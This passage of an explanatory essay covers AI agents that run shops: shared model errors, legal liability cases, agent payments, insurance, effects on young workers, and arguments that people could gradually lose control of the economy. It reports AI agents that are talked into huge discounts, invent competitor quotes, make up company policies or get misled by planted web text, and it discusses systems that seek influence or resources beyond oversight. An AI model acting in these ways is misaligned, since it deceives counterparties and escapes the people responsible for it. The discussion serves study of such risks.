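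The largest recent example of a bad update came in July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. No language model was involved. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many firms had to repair their computers by hand, and airlines cancelled flights for days.

### What financial authorities have said

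Financial regulators have studied these problems longer than those who oversee shops. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar models or data may take similar positions and make a shock worse by reacting to it in the same way. It also said that a trading model could learn to make crises more likely because they are profitable.

The Financial Stability Board, which brings together central banks and finance ministries, listed the same kind of correlation among its concerns in 2024, along with reliance on a small number of AI suppliers. Its October 2025 report, which was mostly about how to measure these risks, found that authorities were at an early stage of monitoring them and lacked data on which firms depend on which suppliers. In January 2026 the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the Bank of England, the financial regulator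 and the Treasury for waiting to see what happened, and called for stress tests designed around AI.

These bodies are describing what could happen, partly by analogy with events like the flash crash, and none claims that AI agents have already caused a crisis. But their complaint about missing data applies even more to retail, where no authority collects data on which models businesses such as bakeries use to order supplies.

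### Varied models, circuit breakers and staged updates

Firms could reduce the risk from shared errors by using different models, but the benefit is smaller if those models tend to make the same errors. Suppose the 1,000 shops divide equally among four models, with a correlation of 0.3 between the errors of shops that use the same model. If different models' errors were uncorrelated, the standard deviation would fall from 55 to about 27. With a correlation of 0.1 across models, which the exam results make more plausible than zero, it would fall only to about 39.

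No single shop has much reason to choose a different model for the sake of diversity, because each does best with the most accurate agent it can afford. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that a group of firms can make worse decisions overall when they all adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than what any one of them used before. A large wholesaler or an insurer might have more reason to encourage diversity, since it bears the losses when many shops fail at once. It could charge less to customers who use a less common model. Diversity is a less dependable remedy for pricing problems, as the market shared by Gemini and Claude showed.

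A circuit breaker can catch a bad order even if nobody predicted its cause. For example, a wholesaler's software could hold any order more than three times a shop's usual size, or all new orders if the day's total is far above normal, until a person has checked them. This would also delay legitimate large orders, such as one from a café catering a wedding. Breakers can also cause harm if many trip at once. If 1,000 agents pause their bread orders on the same evening, the wholesaler has no orders and the cafés have no bread. China introduced a circuit breaker for its stock market in January 2016 and suspended it within a week, after it had closed the market early twice and was widely blamed for making investors rush to sell before trading stopped.

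Staged updates limit how many firms a faulty model reaches, if someone monitors the first group and the group is large enough. Suppose an update raises a shop's daily chance of placing a bad order from 1% to 10%, and the provider tries it on ten shops for three days. There is a 96% chance of at least one bad order. But there would be a 26% chance even at the old rate, so one bad order is weak evidence that the update is faulty. With 50 shops, the provider would expect 15 bad orders instead of one or two, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

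Of the three remedies, staged updates seem the easiest to adopt, because a handful of providers can stage them without thousands of shops changing anything. But they only catch faults that appear soon after an update. If an update released in June makes agents misjudge Christmas demand, the fault won't show until December, so firms will still need the order limits.

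## Who answers for what an agent does

Order limits stop some bad orders, but someone has to pay for those that get through. A small business owner in the UK wrote on Reddit that a customer had talked his AI chat assistant into a 25% discount, bargained it up to 80%, and then placed an order for more than £8,000. When the owner tried to cancel the order, the customer gave him three days to honour it or face the small claims court. Hindustan Times reported the post in *Internet mocks business owner for using AI after chatbot gives 80% discount*, but nobody seems to have verified it, and no court has ruled on the dispute.

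An AI system is not a legal person, so it can't own or owe money, and the customer can't sue it. Courts attribute its acts to a person or company, usually the firm that deployed it. But that doesn't settle whether the firm has to keep the promise, who ultimately bears the loss, or whether anyone can be punished.

### Is there a contract?

In most of the United States, a program can make a contract for its owner. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law that 49 states have adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program that acts without a person reviewing each action. Such a program can form a contract with a person, or with another such program even if no human knew about it. The Massachusetts General Court enacted this rule almost word for word in *Section 14*. According to the model law's official comments, the necessary intention comes from programming and using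 the machine, so an owner can't escape a deal just because he never saw it.

The drafters had simpler machines in mind. One of their examples is a carmaker's computer that orders parts within programmed limits. They foresaw that AI might let programs "act autonomously, and not just automatically", and left it to the courts to adapt. Unlike the carmaker, which chose its limits, the shop owner apparently never chose anything like an 80% discount, so a court would have to find his intention in the decision to let an assistant negotiate at all.

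Even if there is a contract, the firm may be able to cancel it because of a mistake. The model law protects a person who makes an error while dealing with a firm's program, such as ordering 100 shirts instead of 10, if the program gave no chance to correct it. The person has to report the error promptly, return the goods and not have benefited from them. A firm whose own program makes the error doesn't get this protection and usually has to rely on the general law of mistake. Under that law, US courts often let a party out of a seriously mistaken deal if the other side knew or should have known about the mistake.

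An agent's plausible promises may be more dangerous to its owner than its absurd ones. A customer who bargained a discount up from 25% to 80% would struggle to claim that he noticed nothing odd, but one who accepts an unrequested 15% discount has no reason to suspect an error. If an agent wrongly gives 1,000 customers $5 off, the shop loses $5,000 and probably can't get any of it back.

### The Air Canada case and a Chinese contrast

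The best-known ruling on a chatbot's promise is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, a chatbot on the airline's website told him he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after buying his ticket. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, didn't allow this for completed trips. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told him.

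Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called the airline's argument "a remarkable submission" because it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. He ordered the airline to pay $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of 812.02 Canadian dollars.

Rivers found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer. He didn't find that Moffatt had a contract for the lower fare. The ruling is therefore narrower than people often suggest when they cite it as proof that a firm must keep every promise its chatbot makes. An airline that had tested its chatbot carefully might have won, and so might one whose customer had tricked the chatbot.

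Air Canada also defended itself badly. It had already admitted to Moffatt that the chatbot used "misleading words", and it never gave the tribunal the contract terms it relied on. In a mailing-list post titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the legal academic Steve Hedley (2024) described the ruling as a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, though its basic point about websites would be hard to dispute.

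China's Hangzhou Internet Court reached a different result in January 2026. A man named Liang had asked an AI system about a university, and it invented a campus. Sixth Tone reports that when he proved it wrong, it offered him compensation and suggested that he sue. He sued for nearly 10,000 yuan, and the court dismissed the claim. Gowling WLG's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case* explains that the court did not treat the AI's promise of 100,000 yuan as the provider's own intention, since an AI is not a legal subject and cannot act as anyone's agent. Liang had to prove that the developer was at fault and that he had suffered harm.

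The two results are compatible. Air Canada's customer asked the airline's own chatbot about its fares and lost money by believing the answer, whereas Liang used a general search assistant and couldn't show a loss. But if a court applied the Hangzhou reasoning literally to a shop, no customer could rely on a price the shop's agent quoted. The US model law avoids this problem by treating the program as the shop's tool.

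Invented promises can also harm firms when nobody sues. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes how a support bot at Cursor, which makes programming software, made up a policy in 2025. The company had to apologise, and some users said they were cancelling.

### Where attribution is unclear

#### An agent that ignores its instructions

Suppose an owner tells her agent never to give more than 10% off, and it gives a customer 20%. She probably still has to honor the discount, because the customer couldn't have known about the limit. Courts similarly hold a firm to what a human employee agrees to when the firm has led outsiders to believe that the employee has authority. The owner would be safer with a notice at the checkout that a person must confirm any discount above 10%.

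#### A fault in the model

If the owner did nothing wrong and the model was faulty, the customer can still claim against her shop. The owner can then try to recover the money from the model's developer or the firm that built the scaffold. Contracts for business software commonly cap such claims at about a year's fees. Under that cap, if she pays $1,200 a year for the agent and it loses $5,000, she bears at least $3,800 herself.

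Product liability law offers little help to a shop that loses profits because of a faulty agent. The EU's new directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, makes producers of defective software liable without proof of negligence. But it compensates only individuals who suffer injury, damage to private property or loss of personal data, so it doesn't cover the shop's lost profits.

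#### Two agents

When both sides of a deal use agents, it is unclear whose knowledge counts. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in 2020 in *Quoine v B2C2*. A fault on a cryptocurrency exchange had caused trading programs to make deals at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the deals, arguing that they were a mistake. The majority judged the case by what the winning program's author knew and intended, mainly when he wrote it. He hadn't been trying to exploit such an error, so his company won.

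That approach worked because the program followed fixed rules. A shop owner may have told her agent only to "make a profit", while the agent recognised during a negotiation that the other side had misplaced a decimal point. A court that looked only at the owner's knowledge would let her keep the gain. If the court treated the agent's notes as her knowledge, she could lose the deal because of something she had never read.

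#### Punishment

A court can order a shop to pay damages, but punishment often requires proof of intent. If an agent gives a supplier an invented quote from a competitor, as several did in simulations, the supplier will have trouble proving fraud against an owner who knew nothing about it. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin proposed in 2024 that the law judge AI by objective standards of behaviour and hold the people and companies behind it responsible. US regulators can already act against a firm for deceptive practices without proving that anyone meant to deceive.

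A fine takes the owner's money, and a court can ban her from running a company. Neither deters the agent, so these penalties work only if they lead a person to supervise the agent better.

### When the agent manages people

Luna manages the staff at Andon Market, but Andon Labs employs and pays them, according to the local news site SFist. An employee with an unpaid wage claim therefore has a company to sue. The Next Web observes that responsibility is harder to assign when an agent has no person or company behind it.

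A new California law regulates dismissals like Luna's first one, which people at the lab prompted and carried out. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) records that the bill became law on 30 September 2026 and applies from 1 July 2027. Employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* explains that if an employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate the output using the underlying information or other evidence, such as personnel records or witness interviews. The employer can't use output that the reviewer is unable to corroborate.

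The employee must also get a separate written notice that the employer relied primarily on the system and that a person checked the result. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that flags someone for frequent absence. If the file shows that the employee was on protected leave, the employer can't use that flag to dismiss them. The article's start date of January 2027 conflicts with the Act.

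This is a better safeguard than an approval button, but legislators weakened the bill before passing it. An earlier version let workers sue for damages themselves and demand a copy of 12 months of their data. Under the final version, the Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor enforces the rules, and employees can ask only for a description of the data. The new law doesn't cover hiring or independent contractors, so it wouldn't apply to Luna's job interviews, though California's existing discrimination rules do cover automated hiring.

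The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper review takes two hours of a manager's time at $40 an hour, it costs $80. If the penalty were the only concern, an employer who thought the chance of being caught was less than 16% would expect to save money by skipping the review. But a wrongful dismissal claim could cost far more.

An employer can also avoid the duties by not relying primarily on the system. At Andon Market, Andon Labs hinted at the result it wanted and Luna agreed. The lab could argue that it made the decision itself, which might free it from the notice requirement, even though Luna's recommendation made the dismissal look more neutral than it was.

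Suppliers of the software may also be liable. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a rejected job applicant claims that Workday's screening software discriminated against him. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. The ruling is preliminary, but it suggests that developers can't always leave responsibility to their customers.

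The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they recruit, dismiss or monitor workers, or allocate work to them. Employers will have to assign competent people to oversee these systems, keep logs for at least six months and tell workers before using one. These duties were meant to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, so the agent that manages the Stockholm café can operate for another year without them. EU data protection law already restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects on people, but it has exceptions and is less restrictive if a person takes a real part in the decision.

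### Accounts, payments and permission

An agent can't open an ordinary bank account. US banks have to verify a customer's name, address, date of birth and identification number, and an agent has no birth date or passport. For most company accounts, banks also have to identify a person with significant responsibility for running the business. An agent can control a cryptocurrency wallet without any of these checks, but landlords and bakeries usually want ordinary money.

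Agents spend through somebody else's account, so liability can depend on what that person allowed. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised charges to $50, but a charge by someone with the cardholder's permission doesn't count as unauthorised. In Anthropic's trading experiment, an agent bought a man a snowboard he already owned. He would have trouble disputing that purchase as unauthorised, because he had let the agent buy things for him.

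Payment companies are trying to record more precisely what an agent has permission to do. In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol with more than 60 other companies. The protocol records permission in mandates, which are digitally signed and hard to alter.

| Mandate | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Limits within which the agent may buy while the customer is away | Running shoes, size 9, for under $120 by Friday |
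| Cart | The exact goods and price the customer approves | One named pair for $104 |
| Payment | Information for the bank and card network | An agent took part, and the customer was absent |

A cart mandate suits an agent that buys only after a person approves the purchase, while an intent mandate suits one with more freedom. Both help settle disputes when a customer denies having asked for shoes, or when an agent spends $150 on a pair, over the customer's limit. Neither shows whether the agent chose well. If planted text on a website leads the agent to pay $119 for shoes worth $60, the signed record will still show that it stayed within its limits. Better records could therefore leave customers with losses that a bank might otherwise have refunded.

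A retailer may be able to keep an agent off its website even when a customer has given the agent permission. In March 2026, after Amazon sued, Judge Maxine Chesney barred the shopping assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's systems. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), she found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken computer-crime laws by continuing after Amazon told it to stop.

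The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out that order on 4 August. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the ruling depended on who "accessed" Amazon's computers. The browser runs on the shopper's machine. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity and gets instructions back, but Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The judges concluded that the shopper accesses the site, using the assistant as a tool. On 10 September the court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

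The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* describes the decision as the first federal appeals ruling on agents' access to websites. But the ruling concerns a temporary order, and the case continues. An agent that visits Amazon from its developer's own servers might fare worse in court. Retailers can still use their terms of service to restrict agents.

Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that the decision may give AI developers some protection. By the same reasoning, if the shopper is the one accessing Amazon, Amazon may also hold the shopper responsible when the agent breaks its rules, though it has little reason to sue its own customers.

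### What insurers will cover

A firm could insure against its agent's mistakes, but some insurers are becoming less willing to cover them. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI from certain policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions at that time. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. A business owner whose general policy includes such an exclusion may not find out until she files a claim.

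Armilla, a start-up, sells specialist insurance against AI failures, underwritten by insurers at Lloyd's of London. When the cover launched in 2025, Armilla gave a chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85% as an example of what it would cover. This protects a firm against an agent that gets worse, but not necessarily against one that was wrong from the start, for example about an airline's bereavement fares.

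Insurers have good reason to be careful. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not thousands of losses at once from one AI supplier's error. For example, if many shops' agents share a model, a fault in it could lead all of those shops to claim in the same week.

### Proposals to change the rules

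#### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a firm would pay for harm its agent causes even if the firm had been careful. One argument for this is that an employer generally pays when an employee carelessly harms someone at work, but the victim of an AI system may have to prove that the firm itself was careless.

Suppose a person makes a $1,000 error in 1% of decisions and an AI agent makes one in 4%. The employer pays for all the person's errors, which costs it an average of $10 per decision. The agent's errors do an average of $40 of harm per decision, but if only one in five victims can prove carelessness, the employer pays only $8. It therefore saves money by switching to the agent, even though the agent makes more errors. Strict liability would remove the need to prove carelessness, raising the employer's cost to $40 per decision.

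The European Parliament called for strict liability for high-risk AI in 2020. The European Commission proposed a milder, fault-based directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. The Hangzhou court warned that strict liability could hinder innovation, according to Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations*. A small shop can't inspect or repair a model, so critics can reasonably ask why it should pay for the developer's fault. Strict liability would delay roles in which mistakes hurt outsiders, such as hiring or giving medical advice, but would hardly affect stock ordering, where the firm already bears most of the losses.

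#### Compulsory insurance

Liability does little for a victim if the firm can't pay. A shop with $60,000 in the bank can't cover a $1 million claim, so its owner has less reason to worry about the other $940,000. Compulsory insurance would make her pay for that risk through her premium, as drivers do.

Car insurers can set prices from decades of accident records, but an agent's record can quickly go out of date, since its model may change twice in a year. Insurers would probably offer cheap cover first for agents in customer service, where firms have millions of past conversations to show them. Cover for agents that manage staff would come later, even if agents became good at it, because there would be so few cases from which to calculate a price. Insurers would then have considerable power over which roles firms give to agents.

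#### Registration

Alan Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024 that each agent carry an identifier linked to information about the system and the people responsible for it. A supplier could then check who is responsible for an order before shipping it. Identifiers would help most with purchasing and shopping, where agents deal with strangers, and would do little for an agent that only keeps one firm's books.

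But swindlers have no reason to register honestly, and a public register could expose what ordinary people buy. Requiring identification only for large payments would avoid some of these problems, since banks already know who owns the account.

#### Companies without human members

A program might be able to control a company, which is a legal person and can own property and sign contracts. Shawn Bayern argued in the 2010s that somebody could arrange this by founding a US limited liability company, writing an agreement that makes it follow the program's decisions, and then resigning as its only member. Matthew Scherer replied that the statutes don't allow this. Lynn LoPucki thought they might, and warned that criminals would find such companies useful because nobody could go to prison for what the companies did.

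The practical obstacles may matter more than the legal theory, since the company would still need a bank that accepts it without a responsible person. If banks began to accept such companies, online shops would probably be the first whole businesses to run this way, because they need no premises, licences or staff. But the agents running them wouldn't be better at finding customers than the agents that have already tried.

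#### Limited legal personality

A more direct proposal is to make the agent itself a legal person with restricted rights, able to own money and be sued. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most advanced robots might become "electronic persons". More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the following year. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued that people would use such persons to avoid their own liability. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein have since defended giving AI systems rights to property and contracts, on the grounds that advanced systems would gain more from trading with people than from fighting them. Their argument concerns systems with goals of their own, so it is not a reason for a shop owner to want her stock agent to be a legal person.

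Legal personhood for AI, which Utah and Idaho have banned, would do the most to change the order in which agents take on roles. If an agent had $10,000 of its own and its owner owed nothing beyond that, she could let it negotiate a $500,000 supply contract early, because the supplier would bear most of the possible loss. A sensible supplier would then demand a deposit or the owner's personal guarantee, which would make her responsible for the agent again.

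## Jobs, ownership and human control of the economy

Suppose an agent runs a shop well, treats customers fairly and breaks no law. The owner saves money, but the manager who lost her job to the agent probably has nobody to sue, because courts and insurers mostly deal with agents that make mistakes. If thousands of owners replace managers with agents, more of the economy's income may go to the companies that own the models, and people may have less say in how the economy works.

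### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence on jobs comes from payroll records of millions of US workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, found no sign of economy-wide job losses from AI. But in June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in less exposed occupations. The gap was 15% a year earlier, and experienced workers had no comparable gap.

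The 19% is the gap in employment between young workers in more exposed occupations and those in other occupations, not the share of young workers who lost a job. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment in this age group fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others. If both groups had started at 100, they would have ended at 89 and 110, and 89 is 19% less than 110. Most of the adjustment came from firms hiring fewer young people, rather than from dismissals or resignations.

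Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the type of knowledge matters. Beginners rely heavily on what they learned from textbooks and written procedures, which language models also learn from, while experienced workers know things that nobody has written down.

They don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, and some of the trends began before AI was widely used. The gap is also larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. But government records show a similar pattern. According to *You're (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau working paper, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed industries and states fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release.

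Remote work is a rival explanation. Lambert and Schindler (2026) point out in *The Broken Ladder* that the occupations most exposed to AI are largely jobs people can do from home. Ranking occupations by AI exposure and by suitability for remote work gives a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean the rankings were identical. Remote work makes beginners harder to supervise and slower to learn, and in a study that measures only exposure to AI, these effects may look like effects of AI.

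Lambert and Schindler used records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the US, UK, Canada and Australia. When they tested AI and remote work separately, much higher exposure to either one predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they tested both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

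The timing also favours remote work as the explanation. In *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, published in his newsletter Forked Lightning, the Harvard economist David Deming notes that junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find their gap after controlling for remote work, and it kept widening into 2026, a year Lambert and Schindler's data don't cover. The two explanations could both be right, as Deming's title suggests, because a junior's work is easier to give to an AI once an office has turned it into files and written instructions.

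Unemployment figures are less alarming. Recent graduates did have a higher unemployment rate than all workers in June 2026 (5.7% compared with 4.1%), according to NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). But Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no spike in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers. Nor did it rise significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without a degree. Including people who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate didn't show a significant increase either.

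Employment in exposed occupations can show a 19% gap without a spike in unemployment, because a graduate who wanted to write software but works in a café still counts as employed. Heavy users of AI are also still hiring beginners. NPR cites a study of more than 21,000 US firms by Ramp and Revelio Labs, a workforce research company, which found that entry-level headcount grew by 12% over two years at the firms that spent most heavily on AI. Growing firms may buy more of everything, including AI, so the spending may not have caused the hiring.

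AI probably explains some of the gap, but nobody can yet say how much.

### Losing the jobs in which managers learn

None of these studies looks specifically at firms that have given an agent a manager's role. Giving agents these roles would remove jobs that usually pay better than the ones below them. It would also weaken the route into management, since a shop assistant often learns to order stock and write rotas as a deputy before taking over a shop.

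Lambert and Schindler's model of hiring can show why. They treat a junior worker partly as an investment, whose value to the firm is, in simplified form,

V_J = (p + λ·V_S) ÷ (r + λ + δ)

Here p is the firm's yearly profit from the junior, λ is the rate at which juniors become senior workers, V_S is the value of a senior worker, r is the firm's discount rate and δ is the rate at which juniors leave.

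Suppose a trainee costs a shop $5,000 a year more than he brings in. If λ is 0.25, r is 0.05, δ is 0.2 and a senior worker is worth $60,000 to the shop, the trainee is worth $20,000. If an agent takes over most of the manager's work and a senior worker's value falls to $20,000, the trainee is worth nothing and the shop has no reason to hire him, even though the agent does none of his tasks. These figures are invented, and Lambert and Schindler apply their model to remote work rather than agents. A shop would probably still hire people to fill its shelves, as Andon Market does, but it would have less reason to teach them other work.

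Employers seem readier to use AI for simple work than for the more complex work beginners might move on to. In *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine a lasting need for extra capacity. They told some managers that the work was standardised and others that it required judgement and knowledge of the context. The second group was 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring a beginner. Managers expected AI to reduce their hiring of both beginners and experienced workers, though the fall was smaller for experienced workers, whose hiring Rost and Stephany had predicted would increase. These are stated intentions, and firms may act differently.

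Rost and Stephany ask how firms will develop experienced workers if AI does the tasks that beginners learn from. A single firm can hire people whom other firms trained, but that stops working if every firm relies on it. Firms would also have fewer people able to check their agents. In Stockholm, baristas who knew the café's oven caught Mona's mistake with the eggs. An owner who has never ordered bread, and employs nobody who has, can't really review an agent's bread order before approving it.

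After its first shop trial, Anthropic was unsure whether AI middle managers would replace many existing jobs or create a new category of businesses. The San Francisco shop fits the second possibility, because Luna hired people and no human manager lost a job. But the shop has lost money, so those jobs depend on how long Andon Labs is willing to pay for them.

### Where the savings go

Suppose a shop replaces a manager who earns $60,000 a year with an agent that costs $10,000. If the shop has many competitors, it may have to pass most of the $50,000 saving on to customers through lower prices, but if it has few, the owner can keep the money. If only one company sells an agent good enough for the job, that company can raise its fee until little of the saving is left for anyone else.

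Model companies don't appear to have much power over shops yet. Several companies sell competing models, and a shop can use an ordinary inventory program to order stock, as in AutoVend. But a firm that has built its records, instructions and software around one agent may find it expensive to switch. A model company could also change its terms for thousands of shops at once, whereas a human manager who wants better terms can threaten to leave only one.

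*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) notes that workers have received around 60% of US national income for over a century. If agents replaced workers throughout the economy, much of that income could shift to people who own companies, computers and land. Households that own none of these would then depend on redistribution.

People with weaker agents might also get worse deals, as they did in Project Deal. If a household spent $20,000 a year through an agent that paid 5% too much, it would lose $1,000, perhaps without noticing. But the agents in Project Deal haggled over second-hand goods, whereas most shops have fixed prices. The risk is greater for rents, loans and repairs, where firms can quote different prices to different people.

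### The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*

Discussions of AI risk often focus on a system that seizes power suddenly. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of the economy, culture and government even if no AI ever tries to take it:

1. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work and cooperation.
2. If AI can do the work, they will need people less.
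3. Firms and countries that keep people in charge will lose to competitors that don't.
4. People will therefore lose influence, and losing it in one area will make it harder to keep in another.

Their example of the first point is a customer buying a cup of coffee. She can buy it because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and she has money to spend mainly because she works too. This works even if nobody cares about her. If agents and machines did most of the work, she would need another source of income, and producers would have less reason to make what she wants.

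Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may be richer than today but have little say over what the economy does. In the absolute case, they struggle to get food or energy because AI systems outbid them for land and electricity. Kulveit and colleagues consider a permanent loss of human influence an existential catastrophe, and think it could lead to extinction.

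The AI researcher Paul Christiano raised a similar concern in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. He warned of a slow catastrophe in which machine learning makes people much better at getting "what we can measure". An agent that sells more snacks, for example, gets credit for it whether or not its customers are better off. Christiano also warned that training could produce systems that try to expand their own influence.

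In 2023, Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell described a "production web", a scenario in which companies automate their decisions to act faster, then prefer to trade with other automated companies because those deals close sooner. Eventually the companies supply each other and have no commercial reason to protect people. Agents in Microsoft's simulated market tended to accept the first offer, which is some evidence for the preference for speed. But the simulation doesn't test the rest of the argument, because none of its customers depended on wages.

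Critch later estimated a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI after AGI and dies out as a result. This is a personal judgement rather than a calculation from data. Kulveit and colleagues don't give a probability.

### Owners, customers and voters

Even if agents made all of a company's daily decisions, its human shareholders could still collect the profits and replace the directors. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might stay rich this way, but doubt they would keep their power. They cite Millidge's comparison with the English landed aristocracy, which started in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution. The comparison shows that owning assets now doesn't guarantee influence over the economy later. But the aristocracy lost power to other people, so its decline is weaker evidence that people as a whole would lose power. Shareholder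 control would also do little to protect people who own nothing.

Customers can refuse to buy, and the Stockholm café can't stay in business without them, even if its agent tries to keep it open. But people need money to have this power, so it can't replace lost wages.

Voters could tax AI companies and give everybody an income, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that citizens would then depend on payments from a government that no longer needs their work for its revenue. They compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which tend to answer less to their citizens.

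Norway is a counterexample. It was already a democracy when it found oil and remained one as it grew rich, which suggests that good institutions can outlast the conditions that helped create them. Retired people also keep their votes and pensions even though employers no longer need their work. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that officials, police and soldiers are still human and can refuse an order to cancel an election. If AI did those jobs too, voters would lose that protection. The disagreement is largely about whether institutions built when people's work was needed would survive after AI replaced it.

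So far, the payroll data show no widespread job losses, and every shop with an AI manager still relies on human staff. If adoption takes decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect in *AI as Normal Technology*, governments will have more time to adapt.

Waiting for wages to fall would be risky, however. Kulveit and colleagues describe a possible path, inspired by economic simulations, in which wages rise while AI makes the remaining human work more valuable, then collapse before machines can do everything. Rising wages would therefore not refute their argument, which makes it hard to test early. They suggest tracking other measures, such as how many major corporate decisions AI makes, how much money it spends unsupervised and what share of national income it produces.

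### Competition, regulation and resistance

Suppose two similar shops each have sales of $1 million and a 3% margin, or $30,000 in profit, after spending $20,000 a year on a person who reviews their AI agent's decisions. If one shop drops its reviewer without making more mistakes, it can cut its prices by 2% and still earn as much as before. The shop that kept its reviewer must then either match the lower prices, which reduces its profit to $10,000, or lose customers.

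Competition rewards an owner for removing people only when the agent makes few enough mistakes, and agents in shops don't seem to have reached that point. Some have promised huge discounts, so dropping the reviewer now could easily cost more than $20,000. Owners may be able to remove people sooner in software.

A government can change the result by requiring both shops to have a reviewer. California has taken a step in that direction for decisions to discipline or dismiss staff. Kulveit and colleagues support mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and limits on AI ownership, but expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps. The more money a rule costs firms, the more they gain by lobbying against it or evading it. A country that gives up the benefits of AI may also fall behind one that doesn't. This second problem is smaller for a café, whose competitors are on the same street and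 under the same law, than for a software company with competitors abroad.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues leave out how people resist. He argues that the feedback loops they describe only make matters worse, while real societies also produce unions, protests and new laws that slow a technology down or change its direction. He calls their approach technologically deterministic.

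Jedlička's criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues recommend new laws and say it is still possible to intervene. But Jedlička is right that people already resist, as the finance workers' union did over the Commonwealth Bank of Australia's voice bot. That example also supports Kulveit and colleagues, since the bank still needed people to answer its phones. If the bot had worked, the union would have had less bargaining power. Resistance is likely to work best while firms still need the people who resist.

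Jedlička thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could alone cause a sudden social break, which he calls a "social singularity". In that case, people might keep more control than Kulveit and colleagues fear, but only after serious conflict.

### Could loyal agents protect people?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that making individual AI systems follow their designers' intentions isn't enough to keep people in general in control of the economy. An agent that does what a shop's owner wants has no duty to the shop assistant whose hours it cuts. If a thousand such agents each helped a shop owner replace staff, together they could leave the shops' customers with less money to spend.

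One proposal is to create AI delegates that would argue for ordinary people's interests and keep up with faster negotiations. Such an agent might contest an unfair dismissal or explain a proposed law to someone who can't afford a lawyer. But if employers buy the strongest agents and employees rely on free ones, the delegates could reproduce the inequality they were meant to reduce. Public funding could narrow that gap, but someone would still have to make sure that the delegates served the people they represented and not the government or company that supplied them.

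### Agents that earn for themselves

In its first report on its shop, Anthropic also warned that criminals could finance their activities with an agent that reliably makes money. It added that, in the longer term, more capable AI systems might have their own reasons to acquire resources without human oversight.

The business trials give little evidence that agents can earn enough through honest trade to pay for their own computing. In the tests by Bottleneck Labs and Andon Labs, no business that agents started from nothing made a profit. The highest scores in Vending-Bench 2 are many times the model fees, but the simulation supplies the customers.

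Criminals would find it easier to make money with AI agents, because they can provide the bank accounts and starting capital and don't have to give refunds. One person could have agents run 100 small online shops, which would bring in $5,000 a month if each made $50 after fees. Fraud might become profitable sooner than honest trade, because it doesn't require a good product.

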